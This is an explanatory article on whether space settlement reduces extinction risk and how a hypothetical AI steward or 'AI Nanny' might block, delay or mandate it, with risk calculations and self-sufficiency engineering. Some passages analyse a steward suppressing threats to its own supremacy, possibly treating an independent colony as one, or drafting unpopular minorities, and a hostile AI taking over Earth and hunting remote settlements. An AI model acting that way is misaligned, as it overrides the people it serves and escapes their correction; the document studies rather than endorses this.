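# Space settlement and human survival: would a protective AI block, delay or require it?

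## Space settlement, survival and the idea of an AI steward

Space settlement means a permanent human population living beyond Earth, whether or not it depends on supplies from Earth. No such population exists yet. Supporters have long defended settlement as insurance against human extinction, because people elsewhere would survive a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth. Critics answer that settlement would create its own dangers, including wars between worlds and expansion that nobody could stop. Both arguments concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

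An AI steward is a hypothetical AI with the power and the mandate to protect humanity from catastrophe. It would need a policy on space settlement, because settling space and staying on Earth both carry risks to human survival. That policy would depend heavily on exactly what its designers had told it to protect.

### Kinds of settlement, and how far away they are

An outpost is a place where crews live in rotation and then go home, such as the International Space Station, which has been continuously occupied for more than 25 years. In a supplied settlement, residents stay and may raise families, but they still import essentials. A self-sufficient settlement can keep its people alive, raise new generations and renew its equipment without imports from Earth.

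Independence from Earth comes in degrees. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a feasibility study from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, measures it by how long a settlement could last if deliveries stopped. For any essential material the endurance is

(S − S_min) / D

where S is the usable stock, S_min the smallest stock the settlement can safely run on, and D the yearly shortfall, meaning losses and the needs of growth minus local production. A settlement with 1,000 tonnes above its minimum and a shortfall of 50 tonnes a year has 20 years. Every essential item has its own figure, however, and the shortest one governs. A century's worth of oxygen is little comfort to people who will run out of a vital medicine in eight months. Removing every shortfall is still not enough, because the population must also bear healthy children who can bear children in turn. Turyshev concludes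 that a station living on regular deliveries can do useful science without being a refuge from collapse on Earth. The insurance claim therefore needs the self-sufficient kind of settlement, although most of the near-term plans that people discuss would produce an outpost or a supplied one.

Distance matters as much as supply, because radio signals travel at the speed of light and the delay limits how closely anyone on Earth can supervise what happens elsewhere.

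| Destination | Signal time, one way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 1.3 seconds | about 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are | about 6 to 45 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | about 4.2 years | about 8.5 years |

An authority on Earth could control machines on the Moon in near real time. It could set general policy for Mars, but people or machines there would have to handle emergencies such as a breach in a pressurized habitat, which require decisions within minutes. If a settlement around another star reported an event to Earth, the reply would arrive more than eight years after the event. Travel would take far longer than radio communication. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, takes one percent of the speed of light as a conservative cruising speed for small robotic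 probes, and at that speed a trip to the nearest star would take about 420 years.

Settling other stars would protect humanity from more dangers than settling the solar system would. All settlements in the solar system share the Sun, and their inhabitants could in principle fight one another. A settlement around a nearby star removes the risk of extinction through interplanetary war or a disaster with the home star, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper on how to look for civilizations that have spread across galaxies. That seems right for dangers that stay within one planetary system, but such a settlement gives no protection against a danger that can travel between stars.

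### The insurance claim and the case against it

The standard insurance claim is that some catastrophes could kill everyone on Earth, and that a self-sufficient population on another world could outlive at least some of them. On this view, humanity's survival matters so much that even a partial safeguard is worth a great deal.

The idea is more than a century old. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket theorist, believed that the value of life made it a duty to spread life through the cosmos. Ivliev places him at the head of a tradition that valued expansion for preservation rather than conquest. Between the world wars, British writers such as Olaf Stapledon and J. D. Bernal imagined a future for humanity among the stars. By the later twentieth century, the argument was familiar enough to joke about, and the science-fiction authors Arthur C. Clarke and Larry Niven passed between them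 the joke that the dinosaurs died out because they had no space program.

Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has since become the claim's best-known advocate. In an interview with the magazine Aeon, summarized in The Week's *Elon Musk wants to put a million people on Mars*, he called for a million people on Mars to "safeguard the existence of humanity". In July 2026 he was hoping for a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten years, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. He has also proposed storing human knowledge off Earth in case of a great natural disaster, a world war or a superintelligence that escapes control. OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk propone almacenar "todo el conocimiento de la Tierra"* reports that he said only that the probability of such events is above zero. Lasers would engrave texts and diagrams on stone or similar material, so they could be read without electricity.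 Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) notes that the project has no budget, launch date or official mission. An archive would help survivors rebuild but would save nobody if there were no survivors, so it could complement a settlement but not replace one.

In 2017 Ian Stoner argued that people ought not to colonize Mars, because doing so would damage an object of great scientific interest without a good enough reason. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb replies by imagining a newly discovered pyramid that contains humanity's best chance of a cure for cancer, which nobody can reach without destroying the pyramid. Most people would allow the destruction, even though success is uncertain. Gottlieb reasons that because extinction is worse than cancer, a real chance of preventing it should justify disturbing Mars.

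Stoner had anticipated an appeal to survival. He objected that Mars would protect people only from environmental disasters peculiar to Earth, since settlers would carry war and environmental destruction with them. He also doubted that even an asteroid the size of the one that ended the dinosaurs would wipe out humans, who can use blankets to keep warm. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars too, that distance offers some protection from pandemics, and that Mars could serve as a stepping stone to better refuges. Much of this dispute depends on whether a war would stay on one planet. Gottlieb's main conclusion is only that colonizing Mars is permissible. He treats an obligation to do it as a further question, so an authority that wanted to compel settlement would need a separate argument for that obligation.

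Opponents argue that settlement adds induced risk, meaning risk to human survival that exists only because people settled space. This is a stronger objection than saying that settlement would rarely protect humanity. Its most prominent defenders are the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who worry, roughly, that many independent societies with powerful weapons and no common authority would end up threatening one another. The ethicist Marko Kovic adds that rules for space may have to be in place before settlers leave.

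In *The nutshell kings*, an openly hostile survey of these critics, Ćirković (2022) accuses them of fear-mongering. He finds it absurd to worry about galaxy-destroying weapons in the far future when humans already have weapons that could wreck their only habitat, a threat that will last until they have another. This is a fair criticism of the more exotic weapons in Torres's writing, but a weaker response to the general worry, since dangers on Earth do not show that settlement would add none.

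### The AI Nanny and the singleton

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has given the fullest sketch of something like an AI steward. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people surpass apes, that would protect humanity from its own technology for a limited time. He wanted to give humanity more time before the Singularity, the point at which machines vastly more intelligent than humans would transform the world in ways nobody can foresee.

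Goertzel's case starts from the belief that nobody can halt technological progress. As technology advances, smaller groups can do greater harm, and governments become less able to watch them all. He also thought that a moderately superhuman guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly while it rewrites itself. His last premise is the value judgment that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

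Goertzel's nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and connections to factories, vehicles and buildings. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. But it would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or taking actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who suspected that it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel admitted that the 200-year limit was arbitrary, and that people might start the nanny again if the hard problems were still unsolved by then.

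The time limit is the least settled part of the idea. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever as well as one that delays it until humanity understands it better. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the AI risk discussion site LessWrong, distinguishes a delay of fixed length from one that ends when stated conditions are met. The same entry records an objection from AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggest that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems it is supposed to give humanity time to solve. Goertzel disagreed, largely because his nanny would not radically modify itself. The dispute is unresolved, but one can still ask what a working steward's goals would imply for space settlement.

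Goertzel set no rule about space settlement, but his timetable fits it awkwardly. A probe that left for the nearest star on the nanny's first day, at the speed Ivliev assumes, would arrive some 220 years after the nanny had handed over power. Any policy on interstellar settlement would therefore apply, if it still held, to people living under a different guardian.

Whether a steward could enforce its policy depends on its power relative to others. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could let a great variety of people and institutions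 pursue their own ends.

Bostrom thought a good singleton, a world under one authority, could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot, such as arms races and a race to colonize space that would use up the resources of the cosmos. The danger is that a singleton could turn out bad. When one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbors to do this, and it might last forever. Advocates of settlement complain that humanity keeps all its eggs in one basket, and Bostrom makes the same comparison about a singleton.

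Under his definition, a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Settlement could therefore end a steward's supremacy even without a conflict, by creating a community that the steward did not control. A machine with Goertzel's instruction to suppress threats to its own work might treat an independent Mars colony as one of those threats, even if the colony improved humanity's chances of survival.

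### The steward's objective and its possible policies

A survival-weighted objective ranks outcomes mainly by the chance that humanity survives. Suppose one plan gives a 95 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years with fairly plain lives, while another gives 94 percent with much richer lives. A steward with this objective leans toward the safer plan, unless it gives other goods enough weight to make up for the lost percentage point. Goertzel's nanny has broader goals, since it must also relieve scarcity and avoid what a strong majority would oppose. A purely survival-weighted steward would lack that last requirement unless somebody added it.

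Whether an AI steward supported settlement would depend heavily on its time horizon and on what its objective counted as success. The costs and dangers of building a settlement come early, while a self-sufficient refuge could protect people for as long as it lasted, so a steward with a horizon of a century might reject a project that one with a horizon of a million years would favor. Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A steward tasked only with ensuring survival could therefore accept a safe but permanently confined humanity, while one tasked with reducing existential risk would have to consider whether the confinement was itself the catastrophe.

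A steward could adopt any of three policies toward settlement, or something in between:

- To block settlement is to forbid it indefinitely.
- To delay settlement is to forbid it until stated conditions hold.
- To mandate settlement is to direct resources or people to it whether or not they would choose it.

Permission with limits lies between these. People could settle if they wished, subject to rules on, for example, weapons or machines that copy themselves.

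If nobody could ever meet the conditions for ending a delay, the delay would amount to a block, so a genuine delay needs conditions that somebody can check. A mandate might mean a small tax to fund a Mars base, or ordering families onto ships. Goertzel's rule about majorities would probably stop a steward from drafting the general population, but not necessarily from drafting an unpopular minority.

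A limited search found no published work on whether an AI steward with a survival-weighted objective would block, delay or mandate space settlement. The nearest debate concerns the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the Galaxy is old enough for other civilizations to have spread across it, yet nobody has seen any. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in 2026 that civilizations which delegate large decisions to AI may lose interest in galactic expansion, if prestige and romance were the main reasons for it. Ivliev accepts that AI would change such decisions but expects it to favor quiet, controlled expansion by machines to manage risk. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that if advanced AIs exist and have matured morally, their apparent restraint suggests that humans should not colonize exhaustively either. The inference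 is weak, because the sky would look just as empty if there were no such AIs. This debate is also about explaining what civilizations do, not what a guardian with a particular mandate should choose.

Public debate about AI also covers parts of this question. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of arguments about AI risk, lists five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI would solve existential threats and two who argue that AI would lower the risk of extinction by helping life spread beyond Earth. Neither argument involves a steward that might forbid life from spreading.

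An answer therefore has to draw on fields that rarely cite one another. Risk analysts model how much a second population lowers the chance of extinction, and engineers and physiologists study whether that population could live without Earth. International relations scholars have theories about when separate powers fight, while astronomers and economists model how expansion proceeds once it has begun. Decision theorists study the value of waiting before an irreversible choice, and AI researchers have a measure, called empowerment, of how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about.

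## How much extinction risk a settlement could remove

Suppose first that a self-sufficient settlement already exists. Turyshev shows that it lowers the chance of human extinction by the chance that everyone on Earth dies, multiplied by the chance that the settlement survives if that happens. If the first chance is 1 percent over a century and the second is 90 percent, extinction risk falls by 0.90 percentage points. The result does not require the two worlds' fates to be independent, because the second figure is already the settlement's chance of surviving a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. That chance may be far lower than its chance of surviving an ordinary century.

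A settlement that nobody has built yet needs dates as well. For each year, take the chance that the catastrophe strikes in that year, multiply it by the chance that a settlement is ready by then and survives, and add up the results. In continuous form this is

Δp = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt

where Δp is the reduction in extinction risk, T the period under study, f(t) the probability density for the loss of Earth's population at date t, and q(t) the chance that a settlement is independent at that date and lives through what follows. A settlement that becomes independent the year after the catastrophe contributes nothing.

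In Turyshev's example, a constant hazard adds up to 1 percent over 100 years, no independent settlement exists for the first 30, and any later catastrophe leaves the settlement a 90 percent chance. About seven tenths of the danger falls in the last 70 years, so the reduction is roughly 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 percent, or 0.63 percentage points. The chance of extinction over the century falls from 1 percent to 0.37 percent. Turyshev chose the inputs to show how the calculation behaves, and offers them neither as an estimate of extinction risk nor as a forecast of how well a settlement would do. Other inputs give other answers:

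| Years until independence | Reduction if the settlement's survival chance is 90% | If it is 60% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 points | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Delaying a settlement from 30 years to 50 would reduce the risk it removes by as much as lowering its survival chance from 90 percent to about 64 percent. The wait matters less over longer periods. If the same hazard continued for a thousand years, the total risk would be about 9.6 percent, and a settlement ready after 30 years would remove about 8.3 percentage points of it, provided that its survival chance stayed at 90 percent throughout.

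All these figures are based on a danger spread evenly over time. The astronomer Michael Garrett has argued that advanced AI may arrive before independent settlements do. If AI accounts for much of the danger, a large share of the risk falls in the years when the settlement has no chance of surviving alone. If 80 percent of the century's risk falls in the first 30 years, the reduction drops from 0.63 points to 0.18. This argument holds even if a hostile AI could never reach Mars, because it depends only on AI arriving before the settlement is independent.

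Musk now describes a self-sustaining city on Mars as 20 or more years away, according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a post on a retailer's news blog. Turyshev holds that nobody can yet say when a settlement could be fully independent, because too much of the biology and engineering is unresolved. Garrett's point is somewhat weaker if the danger from AI continues for many decades after AI arrives, or if advanced AI greatly shortens the time needed to build a settlement.

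### What would cancel the benefit

Any extinction risk that settling space creates must be subtracted from the reduction claimed for it. In Turyshev's example, humanity is safer without the settlement if settling space adds more than 0.63 percentage points to the century's chance of losing everyone. That is about one chance in 159 over the century, or one in 11,000 for each of the 70 years in which the settlement stands alone. Nobody can measure a risk that small for societies that do not exist, so when the benefit is of this size, estimates of the danger from war or uncontrolled expansion will be too rough to show whether settlement makes humanity safer.

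A risk created by settlement counts in full against its benefit only if it would kill the settlers as well as everyone on Earth. Suppose settlement raises the chance of losing Earth by one percentage point, but the settlers would survive nine in ten such disasters. The chance of extinction then rises by only 0.1 points. A war between Earth and the settlement would count much more heavily, because whatever destroyed Earth would probably damage the settlement too. Settlers and their suppliers might also acquire fleets of large rockets, or the ability to move asteroids, decades before the settlement could survive without Earth. During those decades, humanity would face the new danger without the protection of an independent settlement.

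Settlement must also compete with other ways of protecting people. Leaving aside side benefits such as science and trade, Turyshev's condition for preferring it is

V × p × (q − e) > C

where V is the value that society places on avoiding extinction, p the chance of losing Earth's population, q the settlement's chance of surviving that loss, e the share of the risk that an alternative on Earth would remove, and C the extra cost of settlement over the alternative. Suppose the alternative halves the risk and the extra cost is one thousandth of V. With a 90 percent survival chance, settlement pays only if p exceeds 0.001 / 0.4, or 0.25 percent. With a 60 percent chance the threshold is 0.001 / 0.1, or 1 percent. If the settlement's chance is no better than the share removed by the measures on Earth, a dearer settlement never pays on survival grounds.

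Those thresholds assume a settlement that is ready on the first day. If it takes 30 years to become ready, a settlement with a 90 percent chance of survival removes only about 63 percent of the risk over a century, and the first threshold rises from 0.25 percent to about 0.77 percent. A settlement with a 60 percent chance removes 42 percent, which is less than the half that the measures on Earth remove if they work from the start, so it is not worthwhile at any level of risk.

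A steward could both reduce risk on Earth and build a settlement. If measures on Earth halved the risk first, the settlement in Turyshev's example would still remove about 0.32 percentage points of the original 1 percent risk. The steward would then have to justify the settlement's full cost, and the full risk it creates, with half the benefit.

### Which threats distance stops

The survival chance in these formulas is an average over very different catastrophes. Distance protects best against asteroids. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose *High risk, low reward* is otherwise skeptical of settlement as protection, accepts that impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are exceedingly unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But people on Earth may also be able to prevent asteroid impacts. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and changed its orbital period around a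 larger companion by about 33 minutes. Whether the method would work against a dangerous object depends on what the object is like and how early astronomers find it. Thorstad also reports a worry that mining companies and armed forces would use deflection technology in ways more likely to send asteroids toward Earth than away from it.

Gottlieb imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid only ten years before impact and that Mars becomes a home for people already alive. Ten years would almost certainly be too short. Turyshev points out that building a settlement takes decades, so a few years of warning would not be enough unless an independent settlement already existed.

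Most deaths from a supervolcanic eruption would come from famine, as dimmed sunlight ruined harvests. A Mars settlement would escape the famine, but so might people on Earth with large food stores and ways of producing food under cover, and they would still have breathable air, water and normal gravity. The settlement would prevent extinction only if the famine killed everyone on Earth, which is much less likely than a famine that kills most people.

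Nuclear war threatens survival in a similar way, though Gottlieb notes that it would have to be global and cause a nuclear winter to count as an existential threat. Assuming settlers on Mars stayed out of the war, distance would protect them from the cold and fallout, but not from losing their supplies. Turyshev warns that a conflict could stop the launches and destroy the institutions that sustain a refuge, so a settlement a few years short of independence might outlive people on Earth only until its spare parts ran out.

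The trip to Mars takes about six months, which could plausibly protect a settlement from pandemics. Musk called the trip an automatic quarantine in July 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Most natural infections would become apparent among the passengers long before arrival. An engineered disease could be harder to stop. Thorstad doubts that people capable of killing every human on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to get it to other planets. They could give it a long incubation period or hide it in cargo. A settlement that learned of an outbreak could turn ships away, but only if it could survive without them.

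Vacuum collapse is at the other extreme. Physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. If some region dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with little or no warning. No planet that people could settle in the foreseeable future would be far enough away to escape it.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage on correlated risks from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord writes that if disease, war or tyranny strikes one planet, it becomes somewhat more likely to strike others. He considers two other risks almost completely correlated, vacuum collapse and unaligned artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable AI whose goals conflict with human ones): "if they affect one planet, they will likely affect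 all."

How much each additional settlement reduces extinction risk depends on how correlated the settlements' chances of survival are. If ten settlements each have an independent 10 percent chance of surviving a catastrophe, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one survives. If either all of them survive or none do, that chance is still 10 percent.

In estimates that Thorstad quotes, Ord puts existential risk over the coming century at one in six, with only one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in 1,000 from climate change. These are one philosopher's judgments, and they include catastrophes that would leave some people alive, so they fit a calculation about extinction only roughly. If settlements existed today and gave perfect protection against natural disasters and climate change, they would remove 0.11 percentage points from a total of 16.7 percent. A 5 percent chance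 of outliving all the other threats would remove a further 0.83 points. On Ord's numbers, then, the insurance claim depends mainly on whether settlers could survive the highly correlated threats of engineered pandemics and hostile AI, against which distance helps least.

### Hostile AI and settlements that cut themselves off

Musk argued in July 2026 that distance also helps against hostile AI, because the signal delay might let settlers stop a computer virus or an AI attack, even one traveling at the speed of light. In a reply that Basenor reproduces, he acknowledged, "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars." He also said that protecting consciousness from extinction was not his main reason for going, and that exploration inspired him more.

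The communication delay between Earth and Mars would give settlers limited protection from a hostile AI. A warning from Earth travels no faster than a hostile signal, so settlers gain time only if somebody raises the alarm before the attack begins. An AI on Earth that was probing a Martian network or trying to persuade a Martian engineer would have to wait several minutes or more for each response, but a copy of it installed on Mars would face no such delay. The protection therefore depends on what software the settlers accept, and a young settlement would probably run on much software from Earth. Turyshev lists shared software and shared command systems among the factors that could make both populations fail together.

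*Space settlement and the time of perils* argues, in reply to Ord, that a settlement could avoid a hostile AI that spreads as information by refusing to receive messages, since such an AI needs a recipient as well as a sender. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or explicitly to preserve humanity, and many of these would ban outside contact and police the ban. Some people would evade it, as citizens of totalitarian states did by listening to foreign radio, but some groups might build their own AI to help block contact. Only a minority of settlements would have to succeed for humanity to have a long future.

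Commenters on the post objected that an AI bent on killing everyone would not need anybody to receive a message, since sending an automated weapon to another planet is far easier than sending colonists. Existing spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlements in artificial habitats would be easier to destroy than Earth. The author replied that an attacker would need strange motives to pursue isolated settlers across the solar system, and that defenders who saw a weapon coming would have time to prepare. A commenter responded that an AI that wanted to turn all available matter into computing hardware would have the same reason to take a remote colony as a remote island on Earth.

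The author also suggested that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology. This seems impossible on Mars or the Moon, where people would need advanced machinery to breathe.

Isolation raises the chance of surviving a hostile AI above zero, but unlike an asteroid impact, the danger would continue for centuries if the AI had taken over Earth. If it had a 1 percent chance each year of finding and destroying the last settlement, that settlement would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five. A steward that counted a Mars settlement as protection against AI would therefore have to specify how long the protection would last.

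### How much a reduction in risk is worth

Turyshev's comparison leaves open how large V, the value of avoiding extinction, should be. Some philosophers consider it astronomically large because humanity might last for millions of years. On that view, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify an enormous cost. Thorstad challenges this view with a simple model taken from Ord.

Let every century of human life have the same value v, and let every century carry the same risk r of extinction. The chance of getting through i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

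v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing afterwards. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything that follows, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

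f × r × v/r = fv

and the level of risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. Removing it completely is worth one century. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and in this model the two effects offset each other exactly.

The larger case depends on a lasting reduction in risk. If the risk in every century falls by a fraction f, the gain is [f/(1 − f)] × v/r. When the risk is 20 percent per century, permanently cutting it by one tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

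Thorstad thinks reducing extinction risk is most likely to have astronomical value if humanity is in what Carl Sagan called the time of perils, a dangerous period that gives way to lasting safety. The period must be short and the risk afterwards very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during the period and 0.1 percent per century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 of a century if it lasts twenty, because humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of reaching safety.

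Thorstad concludes that settlement could not end the time of perils soon enough, because it mostly removes natural risks, and Ord's estimates support this. At a risk of one in six per century, permanent and perfect protection against natural disasters and climate change would be worth about 0.04 of a century. Adding a 5 percent chance of surviving everything else raises this to about a third of a century. To bring the risk down to 0.1 percent a century, settlement would have to remove more than 99 percent of it, so settlers would have to survive hostile AI and engineered pandemics almost every time.

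Settlements around other stars might do that for some threats, because a civilization spread over many light-years could have years to prepare. Thorstad replies that such settlements are many millennia away. If the risk is 20 percent a century, humanity has about an 11 percent chance of lasting ten centuries and about one chance in 70,000 of lasting fifty.

These results depend on the risk being high and coming mostly from threats that cross space. If the risk were 1 percent per century, a settlement that permanently removed nine tenths of it would be worth 900 centuries by the same formula. Settlement is most valuable when the world is already fairly safe and its remaining dangers are confined to one planet.

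Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single agency able to manage its risks, as an effective AI steward would. If a steward cut the risk on Earth to 0.1 percent a century, a settlement with the same delay and survival chance as in Turyshev's example would remove only about 0.06 percentage points in the first century. An induced risk of one in 1,600 would cancel that benefit. Yet each percentage point of survival would be worth far more than before, because humanity could expect a much longer future. A successful steward would therefore have more reason than anyone else to want a safe settlement and to refuse a doubtful one.

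Settlement might also make later centuries more valuable by adding people. Thorstad models humanity spreading through space in all directions at a fixed speed, with the value of a century growing as the cube of elapsed time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk per century is 20 percent, and about 73,500 times as much if it is 2 percent. He doubts that the population would grow this way, and notes that expansion would have to start soon to make much difference. A steward that mainly values survival would count little of this gain.

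### Refuges on Earth and an archive on the Moon

In Turyshev's formula, a refuge on Earth could remove more risk than a more reliable one on Mars, because people could finish it sooner. If a network of bunkers were ready in five years and had a 70 percent chance of preserving a population that could recover, it would remove about 0.66 percentage points of the same 1 percent hazard over the century. A Mars settlement that was ready in 30 years and had a 90 percent chance would remove slightly less. The 70 percent figure is only an illustration.

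Gottlieb doubts that refuges would do so well. He compares Mars with a massive series of bunkers holding provisions for thousands of years, and finds it hard to choose between them. He also cites Nick Beckstead's doubts about well-stocked refuges, and argues that measures on Earth tend to be narrow. For example, a telescope that finds asteroids does nothing about a pandemic. This objection is fair to any single measure, but a government could pay for several. Bunkers are weakest when an enemy stays on Earth and keeps looking for survivors, or when the planet remains uninhabitable for longer than the stores last. A settlement would do better in the second case, and perhaps somewhat better in the first.

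An archive is a more modest safeguard. In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) propose a data store at a staffed lunar base. It would hold about 11 million gigabytes, including 30 million books, about 85 million journal articles, 540,000 films, genetic data on known species and a recent month of satellite images. A laser link from Earth would keep it up to date. NASA has demonstrated a link to the Moon at 622 megabits per second, which is fast enough to send every new book, article and film, but not the full stream of satellite imagery. The archive would also record the events leading to a disaster, so that survivors could avoid repeating them.

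Archives already exist on Earth, including one that stores information on ceramic tablets in a salt mine. Ezell and colleagues worry that a large enough catastrophe could reach even remote sites, and that survivors might not know where to look. People living beside a lunar archive would know where it was and could maintain it, so it would not have to last millions of years unattended.

The archive could shorten a dark age, which is close to what Musk says first drew him to settlement. According to Basenor, Musk came to believe that consciousness had to extend beyond Earth because of the fall of Rome and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which an outpost preserves knowledge through the collapse of an empire. But Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would still depend on whether the people on the Moon could support themselves without supplies from Earth.

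## Whether a settlement could survive without Earth

The calculations above assume a date when a settlement becomes independent and a probability that it survives alone. The evidence on both comes from engineering models and studies of sealed habitats, astronauts and laboratory animals. Turyshev combines much of it in a worked example of a settlement with 1,000 residents.

### Replacing the machines

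Each resident in Turyshev's example depends on 30 tonnes of equipment, not counting the rock and soil piled up as shielding. Repairs slow the loss of this equipment but do not stop it.

| Equipment | Tonnes per resident | Assumed life in years | Replacement per resident, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Pressurized modules and frames | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Power | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
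| Cooling | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Life support, chemistry and medicine | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Industry, vehicles and tools | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Total | 30 | | 1.51 |

If the population grows by 1 percent a year, equipping the newcomers takes another 0.30 tonnes per resident, so the settlement must install about 1.8 tonnes per resident every year. The equipment lifetimes are design assumptions, since nobody has run a factory on another world. Across the range Turyshev considers plausible, the requirement is 1.2 to 3.3 tonnes.

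A growing settlement has to install equipment faster than the old equipment wears out. If K is the stock of working equipment, P the amount added each year and δ the fraction that wears out each year, then

dK/dt = P − δK

The larger the stock, the more of it wears out each year. Suppose the settlers start with 3,000 tonnes, need 30,000, and lose about 5 percent a year. If they add 1,000 tonnes a year, the stock levels off near 19,900 tonnes, when as much wears out each year as they add. If they add 3,000 tonnes a year, they reach the target in about 13 years, compared with 9 if nothing wore out. With the shortest lifetimes in Turyshev's range, adding 3,000 tonnes a year takes 60 years to reach it. These times exclude development and delivery, since they start when the first 3,000 tonnes are already working at the site.

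Making the equipment locally also takes a lot of power. With imported equipment, the 1,000 residents use an average of 11.8 megawatts, more than half of it to light crops. Making all the replacements and additions themselves raises this to 19.5 megawatts, or between 17 and 26 depending on how long equipment lasts. That is about 195 times the 100 kilowatts NASA has set as the minimum output for a lunar reactor it has asked industry for and hopes to develop by 2030.

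Local industry reduces the freight a settlement needs long before it ends the settlement's dependence on Earth. In another of Turyshev's examples, a factory making 100 tonnes of products a year reduces total deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. At full output, it still imports 16 tonnes of materials and parts every year. A settlement that made 99 percent of its equipment by weight could still depend completely on Earth if the remaining 1 percent included its electronics, seals or medicines.

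### When deliveries stop

Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey about every 26 months. If a settlement's supply ships crash or miss one of these opportunities, the next delivery arrives about 52 months after the last successful one. A settlement of 1,000 people would eat 226 tonnes of dry food a year, so if its farms failed at the start of that gap, it would need nearly 1,000 tonnes in storage.

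Medical supplies may run out sooner. Researchers found shelf-life records for 91 medicines on the International Space Station, and 54 of them had a maximum labeled life of 36 months or less. Many drugs remain usable past their labeled life, but a portable blood analyzer on the station needs software updates, an access code and refrigerated cartridges that last six months. A fresh set of cartridges would cover about 12 percent of a 52-month gap in deliveries. A catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth would be much harder for a settlement to survive, because deliveries would never resume.

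Stores also cannot make up for equipment that catches up too slowly after a breakdown. Suppose a water-recycling plant is down for ten days in every 35. While it is running, it must process at least 1.4 times the normal flow, or the backlog of wastewater will eventually overflow any tank, however large.

Testing whole habitats cannot establish the reliability that the argument for settlement as insurance needs. Turyshev calculates that habitats of the same design would have to run for a combined 30,000 years without a catastrophic failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, a 99 percent chance of avoiding one for a century. Showing even a 90 percent chance would take about 2,800 years. Engineers would have to rely on component tests and models of how failures combine, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. Any estimate of a 90 percent chance of survival would therefore come from a model,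 which could miss failures that its builders had not imagined.

### Sealed habitats and the space station

Biosphere 2 is a famous example of an unforeseen failure. In September 1991, eight people began a two-year stay in this sealed glass complex in Arizona, which covered a little over a hectare and contained farmland, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The building's concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off, which hid the cause and kept the plants from using it to make oxygen.

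The Biosphere 2 crew grew about four fifths of their food and lost weight. They used outside electricity, and one of them left briefly for surgery on an injured finger. When oxygen ran low, more was supplied from outside, which nobody could have done on Mars.

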